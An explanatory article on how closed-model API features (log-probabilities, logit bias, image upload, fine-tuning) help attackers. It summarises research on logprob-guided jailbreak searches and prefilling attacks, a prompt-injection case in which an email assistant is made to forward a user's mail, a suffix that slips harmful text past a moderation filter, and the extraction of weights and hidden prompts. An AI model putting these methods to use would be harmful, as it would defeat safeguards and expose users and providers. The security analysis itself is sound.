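# Log-probabilities, logit bias, image upload and fine-tuning access: how API features of closed AI models help attackers

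## What do log-probabilities, logit bias, image upload and fine-tuning let a customer do?

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, set by training, and anyone with a copy can run, study and retrain the model at will. Companies such as OpenAI and Google instead sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send a prompt to the company's servers and get text back. The companies also train their models to refuse some requests, and may run separate filters on inputs and outputs. The word "safeguard" covers both the training and the filters.

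Many of these APIs do more than return text. Some report the probability the model assigned to each word. Some let the customer make particular words more or less likely, upload images, or train the model further on their own examples. These features all have ordinary commercial uses, but researchers have shown that each can also help an attacker.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one based on those scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

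Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, split the computation into two stages. Nearly all of the model goes into turning the prompt into a single internal vector, whose length is the hidden dimension. A last matrix then multiplies that vector and yields one number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The vocabulary is much longer than the vector: in Meta's LLaMA models the hidden dimension runs from 4,096 to 8,192, depending on the model's size, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. (That mismatch is what makes it possible to steal part of a model.)

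A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it isn't yet a probability. The softmax function makes the conversion. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes everything positive, and divides by the total, which makes everything add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability.

Suppose a model has a toy vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.665 for A, 0.245 for B and 0.090 for C.

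A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of such a probability. For A, B and C the logprobs are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Logprobs are never positive, and a logprob of 0 would mean certainty. These three are still exactly 1 apart, as the logits were, because taking the softmax and then the logarithm shifts all the logits by the same amount. Someone who sees the logprobs therefore knows the gaps between the logits but not their overall level. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that the logprob of a whole sentence is the sum of the logprobs of its tokens.

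A logit bias is a number added to a token's logit before the softmax. Adding 3 to C's logit changes the logits to 2, 1 and 3, which makes C the most likely token at 0.665, with A at 0.245 and B at 0.090. The three probabilities are the same as before, but assigned to different tokens, because 3, 2 and 1 have the same spacing as 2, 1 and 0.

### What the features are for

An API with logprobs switched on returns one for each token of the reply. It can also return the logprobs of the k most likely tokens at each position, called the top-k logprobs, where k is a small number. Developers mostly want logprobs as a measure of confidence. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a Google tutorial (Dong, 2025), the company's Gemini model labels the sentiment of a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. "Neutral" gets a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities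 of roughly 98%, 0.8% and 0.4%. A developer can accept labels above some threshold and send the rest to a person.

Logit bias lets a customer make chosen tokens more or less likely to appear in the model's replies. According to *Create chat completion*, a page of OpenAI's API reference, the customer gives each chosen token a number from −100 to 100. Values between −1 and 1 slightly change the token's likelihood, while −100 should ban it and 100 should force the model to choose it. A developer might use logit bias to keep a word out of replies or to restrict a classifier to its permitted labels.

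Image input needs less explanation. The customer sends a photograph, a chart or a screenshot along with the text and asks about it.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The customer uploads examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer they want, and the provider trains the model further on them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets the minimum at 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. (OpenAI is winding this service down and no longer admits new users.) The customer then gets an API address for a private version of the model that more reliably produces the style or content they want. When the examples contain images, the process is called vision fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) describes how Grab, a food-delivery and ride company, used 100 examples to teach GPT-4o to locate traffic signs and count lane dividers.

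The loss measures how wrong the model still is during training. For each example, it is usually the negative sum of the logprobs of the wanted answer's tokens, so it falls as the model assigns the wanted answer a higher probability. If the wanted answer in the toy case is C, the loss is 2.408. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the steps. A fine-tuning endpoint, the API service that runs the training, usually reports the loss to the customer. OpenAI provides loss figures with the intermediate versions of the model it saves during training. According to Google's 2024 documentation, its developer API gave the mean loss of the training examples at every step. Without these figures, customers would find it hard to tell whether training is working, or whether the model has begun to memorise the examples instead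 of learning from them.

### How much an attacker can see

Security researchers grade access to a model by what it reveals:

- White-box access covers the weights themselves and the gradients, which tell the attacker how fast and in which direction the loss would move if any one number in the input changed slightly.
- Grey-box access covers the model's outputs plus some internal numbers.
- Black-box access covers the outputs and nothing else.

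In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) sort attacks on language models this way and treat logprobs as typical of grey-box attacks. Usage varies, though, and Carlini and colleagues call the commercial models they attacked black-box even though the attack relied on logprobs and logit bias.

Logprobs give a customer grey-box access, and the extent of that access depends on how many logprobs the API returns. Some APIs have returned the logprob of every token in the vocabulary. According to OpenAI's reference page, its API lists at most 20 and returns −9999 instead of the real value for a token outside the 20 most likely.

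Logit bias is harder to classify. The customer sets it, and an API that offered it without logprobs would still return only text, which is black-box access by definition. But it lets the customer learn more from that text. Suppose the API always picks the most likely token, and a customer gradually raises the bias on C. If the reply changes from A to C as the bias passes 2, the customer has learned that the two tokens' logits differ by about 2, even though the API returned no numbers. Carlini and colleagues studied APIs with logit bias and no logprobs as a separate case.

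Image upload alone gives a customer only black-box access, in which they send a picture and get text back. An attacker who wants gradients has to get them from another model with public weights, then hope that an image built on that model also works on the closed one, which researchers call a transfer attack.

Labunets and colleagues classify the loss that a fine-tuning endpoint reports as grey-box. Fine-tuning itself doesn't fit on the scale from black-box to white-box, because the scale ranks what an attacker can see, and fine-tuning lets a customer change a closed model's weights without seeing them.

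### Why a number that improves gradually is worth so much

An attacker who wants a model to begin its answer with a particular text might search for a prompt that achieves this, changing one token at a time. Nearly every change fails, and if the attacker sees only a refusal each time, they can't tell which attempt came closest and should be built on.

The loss solves that problem. In the toy vocabulary, C can stand for the text the attacker wants. Three successive edits to the prompt might raise C's logit from 0 to 0.5, then 1.5, then 2.5, while A and B stay at 2 and 1.

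| C's logit | C's probability | Loss for the target C | Likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 2.41 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.140 | 1.96 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.307 | 1.18 | A |
| 2.5 | 0.547 | 0.60 | C |

If the API always picks the likeliest token, an attacker with black-box access sees A, A, A and then C, with no sign of progress until the attack succeeds. The first two edits look worthless, and the attacker would probably discard them. An attacker who can see the loss knows that both edits helped, keeps them, and looks for the next one.

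A customer can estimate some probabilities without logprobs, because APIs normally draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. If the customer repeated the original prompt a few hundred times, C would appear in about 9% of the replies. This method is impractical for unlikely texts. A text with a logprob of −20 appears about once in 485 million tries, and a search has to compare many candidate prompts, each of which would need its own count.

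So an attacker's search depends heavily on whether the API returns a number for the text the attacker cares about. A list of the most likely tokens often won't include that text, and Labunets and colleagues judge that providers who return few logprobs, or none, leave too little to guide a search effectively. The number can be noisy, as long as it picks out better candidates more often than chance would.

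### What a feature can supply

Besides giving an attacker a signal for optimisation, a feature can provide information about the model's weights, which lets the attacker work out something the provider meant to keep secret. A feature can also let the attacker change the model, in which case they may not need a clever prompt.

| Feature | Access | Signal for optimisation | Information about the weights | Power to change the model |
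|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | Grey-box | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logit bias | Black-box if alone | Indirectly | Yes | No |
| Image upload | Black-box | No | No | No |
| Loss reported by fine-tuning | Grey-box | Yes | Some, through logprobs | No |
| Fine-tuning itself, with or without images | Off the scale | No | No | Yes |

Logit bias can reveal a token's probability indirectly when combined with logprobs. Suppose an API returns the logprob of only the most likely token, so it doesn't show token C, which has a probability of 0.090. A bias of +3 makes C the most likely token, and the API reports its logprob as −0.408. Because the customer knows the size of the bias, they can calculate the original 0.090 from that value. Returning only a short list of logprobs therefore hides much less than it seems to when the customer can choose which tokens appear on it.

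Image upload has "No" in every column, but it gives an attacker another kind of input to manipulate. A prompt is a string of discrete tokens, so a word can't be changed by 1%. An 800 by 800 pixel picture holds 1.92 million colour values, and each can shift by an amount too small for a person to notice. An attacker with gradients from a public model can search these values far more easily than possible prompts. How well the resulting images work on closed models is a separate, empirical question.

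### What the attacker is after

Which kind of help matters depends on the attacker's goal. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who searches for an input that gets the model to produce something its safeguards should block. A signal for optimisation helps with this search. Being able to change the model can make the search unnecessary, since a model retrained to stop refusing will answer the question when asked directly.

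In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that somebody else's model will read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment, so that the model acts against its user or developer. Labunets and colleagues give the example of an assistant with access to a person's email. The person asks for a summary of the latest message, which the attacker wrote, and the assistant follows the instructions inside it and sends the person's emails to the attacker. The text that the attacker wants from the model need not be offensive, so a filter that looks for forbidden content may miss it. The attacker also doesn't need access to the victim's account. Most providers let anyone sign up as a developer, so the attacker can use the API features on their own account to work out the wording, then plant the result where the victim's assistant will find it.

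In parameter stealing, an attacker sends ordinary-looking queries and uses the responses to recover some of the model's weights. No harmful text is involved. It is a form of model stealing, much of which aims only to produce a copy that performs about as well as the original on some set of tasks. Carlini and colleagues wanted the actual weight values. Developers say they keep such details secret for competitive reasons, since the models cost a great deal to train, and for safety, since a model is easier to attack the more an attacker knows about it.

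## How do log-probabilities help someone search for a jailbreak prompt?

An attacker rarely knows the full text of the harmful answer they want, so they can't measure how close a prompt comes to producing it. Researchers instead measure the logprob of "Sure" as the first token of the reply, because models often open with "Sure" when they comply and with words like "I'm sorry" when they refuse. This gives the attacker a score for every candidate prompt, including prompts that the model still refuses.

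The opening word matters because a model picks each token based on the ones before it. Once a reply has begun "Sure, here is", a refusal is unlikely to follow. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) showed this effect in attacks on Anthropic's Claude models in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Anthropic's API let customers write the first words of the reply, a feature called prefilling. With the researchers' prompt and one try per request, Claude 3 Opus complied with none of 50 harmful requests. When they also prefilled an agreeable opening, it complied with 76%.

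OpenAI's API didn't offer prefilling, so an attacker had to find a prompt that made the model produce the desired opening word itself. With log-probabilities, they could keep any edit to the prompt that made that word more likely, even while the model still refused.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used logprobs to guide their search. They wrote a prompt template by hand and added a suffix of 25 tokens, which didn't have to make sense. At each step, their program changed a few neighbouring tokens at random and kept the change if the logprob of "Sure" went up. The program took up to 10,000 steps per request and could restart up to 10 times. For harder requests, they often started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one.

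### Between gradients and guesswork

Someone with a model's weights can use gradients to search for a jailbreak prompt. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising token replacements, then runs the model on the shortlist to see which one lowers the loss most. Logprobs let a customer do the second step on a closed model.

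Gradients turned out to matter less for this search than one might expect. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, built an improved GCG and tested it on Llama-2-7B, a model with public weights. With gradients, it got the model to produce a chosen opening sentence word for word in 94% of cases. With random replacements instead of gradients, it succeeded in 78%, compared with 56% for the original GCG, which used gradients. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, also beat the original GCG without gradients, by about 30%, on the open model Vicuna 7B. So for this kind of search, an API that reveals the loss gives an attacker much of what the weights would.

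Gradients do reduce the number of queries an attacker has to pay for. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that GCG needs up to 256,000 queries, or about $18 at GPT-3.5 Turbo's prices, for one harmful request. Both teams therefore used gradients or loss values from a small public model to pick candidate prompts, and paid to test only the best ones on the target model.

Without log-probabilities, an attacker can still read the refusal, rewrite the prompt and try again. Two automated methods, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), use a second language model to do this and need only the text of the replies. A rewrite can also change the whole framing of a request at once, which a program swapping a few tokens at a time can't do. But a flat refusal gives very little indication of whether the last attempt was better than the one before.

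### What the attacks of 2024 achieved

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PAL (Proxy-Guided Attack on LLMs) on 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with up to 25,000 queries for each. Two of the researchers read the replies and counted only those that were clearly harmful and would help the attacker. Against the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, PAL succeeded on 74% of requests at an average of $0.88 per success. TAP, which doesn't use logprobs, succeeded on 58% at $1.68 per success. The gap is eight requests out of 50, so some of it may be luck.

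The difference was much larger on Llama-2-7B, which the researchers treated as if it were behind OpenAI's API. PAL succeeded on 48% of requests. A simpler version that used random changes and logprobs, but no public model, succeeded on 26%. TAP succeeded on 4%, though that figure came from TAP's own developers, who scored success a little differently.

Hayase and colleagues set themselves a harder target. They wanted GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model, to output an exact harmful string chosen in advance. This isn't quite a jailbreak in the usual sense. It matters more where a model can act for a user, since an attacker may need one precise command. They had 574 strings and a budget of $1 each:

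- 28% needed no search at all, because a prompt that repeated the string was enough to make the model continue it.
- 79.6% succeeded for at most 10 cents each.
- 86.0% succeeded for at most 20 cents each.

The whole experiment cost $80. Most failures involved strings longer than the 20-token prompt. The researchers retried 39 of these with double the prompt length and budget, and all 39 succeeded.

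Andriushchenko and colleagues reported the highest success rates, including 96% on GPT-4 Turbo and 100% on GPT-4o. They used 50 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 rated the reply 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. They concede that a reply with a top rating wouldn't always help an attacker. All these results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

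### How much of the success came from the logprobs?

High success rates don't show that the logprobs caused them. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried their hand-written templates both alone and with the logprob-guided search, so their results allow a rough check.

| Model | Template alone | Template plus search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, standard template | 0% | little change |
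| GPT-4o, customised template | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% |
| R2D2-7B, standard template | 8% | 12% |
| R2D2-7B, template with a harmful example | 90% | 100% |

How much the search helps depends on the model and the starting prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo was so weak that an attacker didn't need the search. On GPT-4 Turbo, it more than tripled the success rate. On GPT-4o and on R2D2, whose developers had trained it to resist GCG, the search achieved little with the standard template, and only a different template substantially raised the success rate. Similarly, Hayase and colleagues succeeded on only two of 20 strings when they started from random tokens instead of a well-chosen prompt. A score that improves gradually is useful only if the search starts from a prompt that small changes can turn into a successful one.

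The table is still an imperfect test of how much logprobs help. The search had thousands of tries that the template alone didn't get, so some of the gain may come from the extra tries rather than the logprobs. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran no control with equal tries and the logprobs hidden. The table could also understate the benefit, because they had used logprobs to refine the customised GPT-4o template by hand, so its 72% already includes some help from them.

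Their Claude experiments come closer to a fair comparison. Anthropic's API returned no logprobs, so they tried a suffix they had optimised on GPT-4. With one try per request and the prompt divided the same way, adding the suffix raised the success rate from 0% to 68% on Claude 3 Haiku, from 2% to 70% on Claude 3 Sonnet and from 48% to 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It made almost no difference on Claude 2.0, where the template alone had reached 92%. The rate stayed at 0% on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, and fell from 70% to 40% on Claude Instant 1.2.

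Those gains came from the suffix itself, not from extra tries on Claude, and the researchers had found the suffix using another company's logprobs. This doesn't settle whether they could have found an equally good one without logprobs, but withholding logprobs evidently didn't fully protect Anthropic while a competitor's API returned them. Prefilling was even more effective. Its success rate reached 100% on every Claude model tested when the researchers allowed up to 100 tries, although the judge wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's replies as successes.

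Hayase and colleagues offer another comparison, on open models. They used Vicuna 13B to optimise prompts meant to make Vicuna 7B output exact strings. Prompts optimised using only the 13B model's loss produced none of the strings, but when the search also used the 7B model's loss, they produced 38.8%. The two search procedures weren't identical, and transfer attacks do worst on exact strings, so access to the target's loss probably helps less with ordinary jailbreaks.

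My reading of all this would be too generous to logprobs if it left out PAIR and TAP.

Sitawarin and colleagues point out that removing logprobs and logit bias would be a simple defence against attacks like theirs, but would not stop methods that work from text alone.

### Steering the answer instead of the prompt

A more recent attack uses logprobs in another way. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, leave the prompt alone and interfere with the choice of each token in the reply. They first collect an aligned model's responses to harmful prompts and train a small scoring model to recognise what a safety-trained model would write. Training took about 14 minutes on one GPU. While the target writes its answer, their program looks at the likeliest next tokens, marks down those that the scoring model considers safe, and picks from what remains:

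adjusted score = logprob − α × safety score

Here α sets the strength of the push, and the program reduces it for tokens with little bearing on safety.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they report that the attack succeeded on 75.2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 52.8% for GCG. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it succeeded on 59.5%, compared with 35.0% for GCG. These figures are weak evidence about current models. The versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo discussed above date from 2023 or earlier, and Andriushchenko and colleagues' template had already reached 100% on the model without logprobs, though with a different judge. On GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the new attack succeeded on only 18.7% of AdvBench requests and 15.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 10.2% and 8.5% for GCG.

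Qian and colleagues also use a lenient measure of success, counting any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. When a GPT judge rated the severity of the GPT-4o replies on AdvBench from 1 to 5, the average was 1.21, close to the minimum. The results also don't isolate the value of logprobs, because the comparison is with GCG, a different attack that can reach a closed model only by transfer.

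The method also requires more from an API than exposed log-probabilities. The attacker needs the top-k logprobs at every position and some way to make the model continue from a partial answer that includes the attacker's choice of token. In describing their GPT experiments, Qian and colleagues don't explain how they made the model continue from such an answer. An API that returns logprobs but always generates its reply from the beginning might not be enough.

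### Where the signal runs out

In early 2024 OpenAI's API returned only the top five logprobs, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that "Sure" was often missing. They and Hayase's team used logit bias to push the word onto the list, then corrected for the bias. PAL's target sentences averaged about 18 tokens, so at two queries per token and 32 candidates per step, 25,000 queries would have lasted only 21 steps. The researchers reduced the number of queries by dropping each candidate as soon as its reply departed from the target.

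In March 2024 OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the returned list of logprobs, which made this shortcut obsolete. Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't need it, because the API by then returned 20 logprobs and they found that a suitable template was often enough to bring "Sure" into the top 20.

The log-probabilities are also noisy, since OpenAI's API returned different values for identical queries even at its most deterministic settings. When Hayase and colleagues scored one prompt 1,000 times, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.068. The best and worst candidates in their search usually differed by at least 3, so noise on that scale mainly slows a search rather than stopping it.

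A bigger weakness is that "Sure" is only a stand-in for what the attacker wants. Only six of PAL's 37 successes on the November 2023 GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated the target sentence, so the score undervalued many prompts that worked. It can also overvalue prompts that fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that very long suffixes sometimes led a model to say "Sure" and then answer an unrelated question.

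Hidden reasoning should weaken the signal further. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before the visible answer, and the probability of the opening word then depends on all the reasoning the model might have produced:

P(Sure | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) × P(Sure | prompt, r)

where r is one possible chain of reasoning. If an API returns logprobs only for the visible answer, the attacker sees the last factor, for a single r drawn at random. The same prompt could score very differently on the next try. The model may also have settled on refusing before the answer starts, in which case small edits to the prompt would barely move the number. This is an argument from how the models work and not an experimental result. Qian and colleagues did attack a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, and report 54.5% on HarmBench, but its weights are public, so an attacker can see the probabilities of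 every token.

The model's logprobs don't reflect a separate output filter, so a search can drive the logprob of "Sure" close to 0 and still produce an answer that the filter blocks. This protection depends on the filter's own scores staying private. Hayase and colleagues attacked OpenAI's moderation service, which checked text for developers and returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. About a third of their harmful strings passed unchanged. After 2,000 requests, they had a single 20-token suffix that let 99.2% of the strings they hadn't trained on pass.

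## How did log-probabilities and logit bias expose part of a model's weights?

In early 2024 Carlini and colleagues showed that logprobs and logit bias could reveal some of a closed model's weights as well as guide a search for prompts. They sent a very large number of ordinary queries and applied fairly basic linear algebra to the answers. This recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in API fees. OpenAI had given them permission, and they deleted the data afterwards.

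### Why the logits give away the last layer

With a hidden dimension of h and a vocabulary of l tokens, the last layer is a matrix, W, with l rows and h columns:

z = W × v

where v is the internal vector and z is the list of l logits. The prompt changes v, but W is the same for every prompt.

Because W has far more rows than columns, the logits can't vary freely. Suppose that the model with the toy vocabulary of A, B and C has an internal vector of only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and that W sets A's logit to v₁, B's to v₂ and C's to 2v₂ − v₁. A prompt that produces the vector (2, 1) then gives the same logits as before: 2, 1 and 0. Other prompts give other logits, but C's is always twice B's minus A's. On a three-dimensional graph with one axis per token, this model's logits therefore always lie on a single plane.

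A customer who knows nothing about W can find that plane by collecting outputs. Suppose three prompts give the logits (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 5). The third list equals 0.5 times the first plus 2.5 times the second. Any further list will also be a mixture of the first two, so the hidden dimension is 2.

Real models work the same way with larger numbers. Each logit list has l entries, but all the lists lie in an h-dimensional space. The attacker sends more than h random prompts, makes the resulting lists the columns of a matrix Q, and finds h by counting the linearly independent columns.

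Because of rounding errors, no real list is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into separate directions and gives each a singular value, a measure of how strongly the data extend in that direction. With exact arithmetic, h singular values would be above zero and the rest would be zero. In practice the rest are tiny but not zero, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th value. The estimate was within 1 of the true hidden dimension on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because about a dozen directions were so weak that they were lost in low-precision arithmetic.

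SVD also provides the layer itself. It rewrites Q as U × Σ × Vᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. But Q is also W × H, where H contains the internal vectors for all the prompts. Putting the two together gives

U × Σ = W × H × V = W × G

where G stands for H × V, keeping only the h directions that matter. The attacker can calculate the left-hand side from the outputs alone, so they know W except for the unknown h-by-h matrix G.

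An attacker cannot remove G completely, however many queries they send. In a simple network, a developer could multiply W by an invertible matrix S and adjust the earlier layers so that they multiply the internal vector by S⁻¹. Every output would stay the same, because (W × S) × (S⁻¹ × v) = W × v. The normalisation steps in real models restrict S to rotations and reflections, which in principle lets an attacker work out about half of G. Carlini and colleagues did this only for a very small model, because the calculation grows too fast to be practical for large ones.

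Still, G is small compared with what the attacker recovers. With a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, W contains roughly 102 million numbers and G about 4 million. When Carlini and colleagues chose the G that best aligned their copy with the real layer, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

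### Recovering the logits that the API hides

This method needs complete lists of logits, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned them. OpenAI's API gave logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, which left out nearly the whole vocabulary. Logprobs also don't show the overall level of the logits.

Logit bias gets around the first problem. The attacker chooses a reference token R, normally the likeliest one, and adds a bias β to some other token i, large enough to lift it into the top five. The API then returns logprobs for both tokens:

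yᵢ = zᵢ + β − N

y_R = z_R − N

Here the z's are the original logits, the y's are the returned logprobs, and N is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the biased logits. The attacker doesn't know N, but it is the same in both equations, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + β

In the toy case, let A be the reference token and give C a bias of 3. The API returns −1.408 for A and −0.408 for C. The formula gives −1.408 + 0.408 + 3 = 2, which is the true gap between their logits. (Carlini and colleagues' paper has a minus sign before β, apparently a slip, since that would give −4.)

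The attacker learns only the differences between logits, but the argument about dimensions still holds. Measuring every logit relative to the same token is equivalent to subtracting that token's row of W from all the other rows, which still leaves a matrix with h columns.

Each reply covers the reference token and four others. For a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, the attacker therefore needs:

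- 50,000 ÷ 4 = 12,500 queries for the full logits of one prompt
- 12,500 × 2,048 = 25.6 million queries for the whole layer, plus a few more because they need slightly more than 2,048 prompts

That fits the result for babbage, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048 and for which Carlini and colleagues report fewer than 40 million queries. Finding the hidden dimension alone takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs logits for just over 2,048 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. I estimate about a million queries for this step, and the reported figure is under 4 million.

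So many queries were affordable because each could use just one input token and one output token. Carlini and colleagues also made the model repeat a chosen token many times, which gave them new logprobs at each repetition and cut the number of tokens they paid for by up to half.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
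| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the hidden dimensions of five OpenAI models, but the researchers didn't extract the final layers of three of them, to keep those weights secure. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

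Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and did publish a figure for the hidden dimension, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still guessed a hidden dimension of 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured number. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. This explanation is plausible, but the measurement alone supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

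The API also gave inconsistent answers to identical queries, which complicated the experiment. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that several slightly different copies of the model were running. Logit bias doesn't change the gap between the log-probabilities of two unbiased tokens, so they used the gap between the top two to tell which copy had answered. Each query could then cover only three new tokens, and they estimated that the full set of outputs for a model of this kind would cost $2,724 instead of $512.

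### Attacks that need fewer numbers, or none

Returning less information doesn't necessarily prevent this. Carlini and colleagues tested a much stricter API that returned only the top token's logprob and allowed only two bias values, 0 and −1. A bias of −1 can't make a token the top one, but it can still reveal that token's probability, because making one token less likely makes all the others slightly more likely, including the top one.

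In the toy case, a bias of −1 on C raises A's logprob from −0.408 to −0.349, which means the sum in the softmax formula has shrunk by 5.7%. A bias of −1 removes 63.2% of a token's contribution to that sum, so C's original probability was 0.057 ÷ 0.632, or 0.090. The attacker has measured this probability without seeing C in a reply. However, small changes like this are hard to measure accurately, and this was the least precise of the methods tested.

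The attack also works without logprobs if the API always picks the most likely token. The smallest bias that makes the model output a given token reveals that token's logit, and finding it by binary search takes about 10 queries per logit.

Changing the bias on many tokens at once is faster. When the API returns token k, the attacker learns that k's logit plus its bias is at least as high as the same sum for every other token. One reply therefore gives hundreds of inequalities. The attacker can learn more from each reply by choosing biases that give every token a similar chance of being returned, since a predictable reply provides little information.

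| What the API returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Reference token and four others | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob only | Bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only | Halving the range, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Text only | Many tokens at once | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Text only | Many tokens at once, balanced | 3.7 | 18.0 |

At 3.7 queries per logit, extracting a layer the size of babbage's would take about 380 million queries, roughly 15 times as many as with logprobs. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost about ten times as much, so babbage's layer might have cost around $120 instead of $12. The extra cost matters more for a large model, and a provider could more easily limit or notice so many queries. But the attack remains possible, though more expensive, under any defence that hides logprobs and keeps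 logit bias, including OpenAI's March 2024 change. In a web article on the work, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the attack had succeeded only because a few providers offered logit bias.

Finlayson and colleagues found another reason the extra cost may not protect a provider for long. In the toy model, someone who knows that C's logit is always 2B − A needs to measure only A and B. Likewise, an attacker who has mapped a real model's h-dimensional space can measure about h logits for a new prompt and calculate the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of queries per prompt from 20,000 to 800. Only one person has to pay for the map, which they can then publish for anyone to use until the provider changes the last layer.

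### Reading a hidden prompt

Full lists of logits can also expose a developer's confidential instructions. Developers who build products on a language model often put a hidden prompt before the user's text. The model's next-token predictions depend on all the preceding text, so they contain information about that prompt.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) fed about 2 million prompts to Llama-2 7B, an open model, and recorded the probabilities of all 32,000 possible next tokens for each prompt. They then trained a second model to reconstruct the prompts from these probabilities. It got 27% of unseen prompts exactly right. Many of its other reconstructions were close, although it tended to get names wrong. For example, it turned a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

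Much of the useful information was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, and the reconstructions were poor unless the second model received almost the entire list of probabilities. A short list of top-k logprobs therefore isn't enough for this method. An attacker can again use logit bias to get the missing probabilities, as Morris and colleagues did with a simulated API that returned only text.

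Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the geometry of the last layer to recover hidden prompts. About h logprobs contain as much information as the full list, so they estimate that an attacker on GPT-3.5 Turbo would need around 4,600 per position instead of 100,277. This made it practical to use many positions in the reply, and later positions can reveal parts of the prompt that the first one doesn't. Their method recovered 51% of hidden prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23% for the best version of Morris and colleagues' method.

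Nearly all the improvement came from the extra positions. With a single position, Nazir and colleagues recovered 24%. The results also varied widely by prompt type and model. On Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 60% of a set of coding prompts but only 13% of a set of conversational ones. On Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model, the best figures were 22% and 5%.

All these reconstructions recovered prompts to open models, where the researchers could read every probability directly. On a closed model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, reading 16 positions would require about 65,000 logits. Collecting them would take about 16,000 queries with five logprobs per reply, or about 240,000 with text alone. The attacker would also need logprobs or logit bias on the requests that contain the hidden prompt. Users of a finished product usually see only its text, because only the developer has access to the API's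 settings.

Hiding log-probabilities doesn't fully protect a prompt. In Nazir and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method that used only the text of replies recovered 21% of the main set of prompts and 17% of the coding prompts.

### What 20 logprobs reveal on their own

Some information leaks without logit bias. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes classifiers that received only a model's top 20 logits and predicted features of the input that the question wasn't about. They were less accurate than classifiers with fuller access, but still did better than chance on many features.

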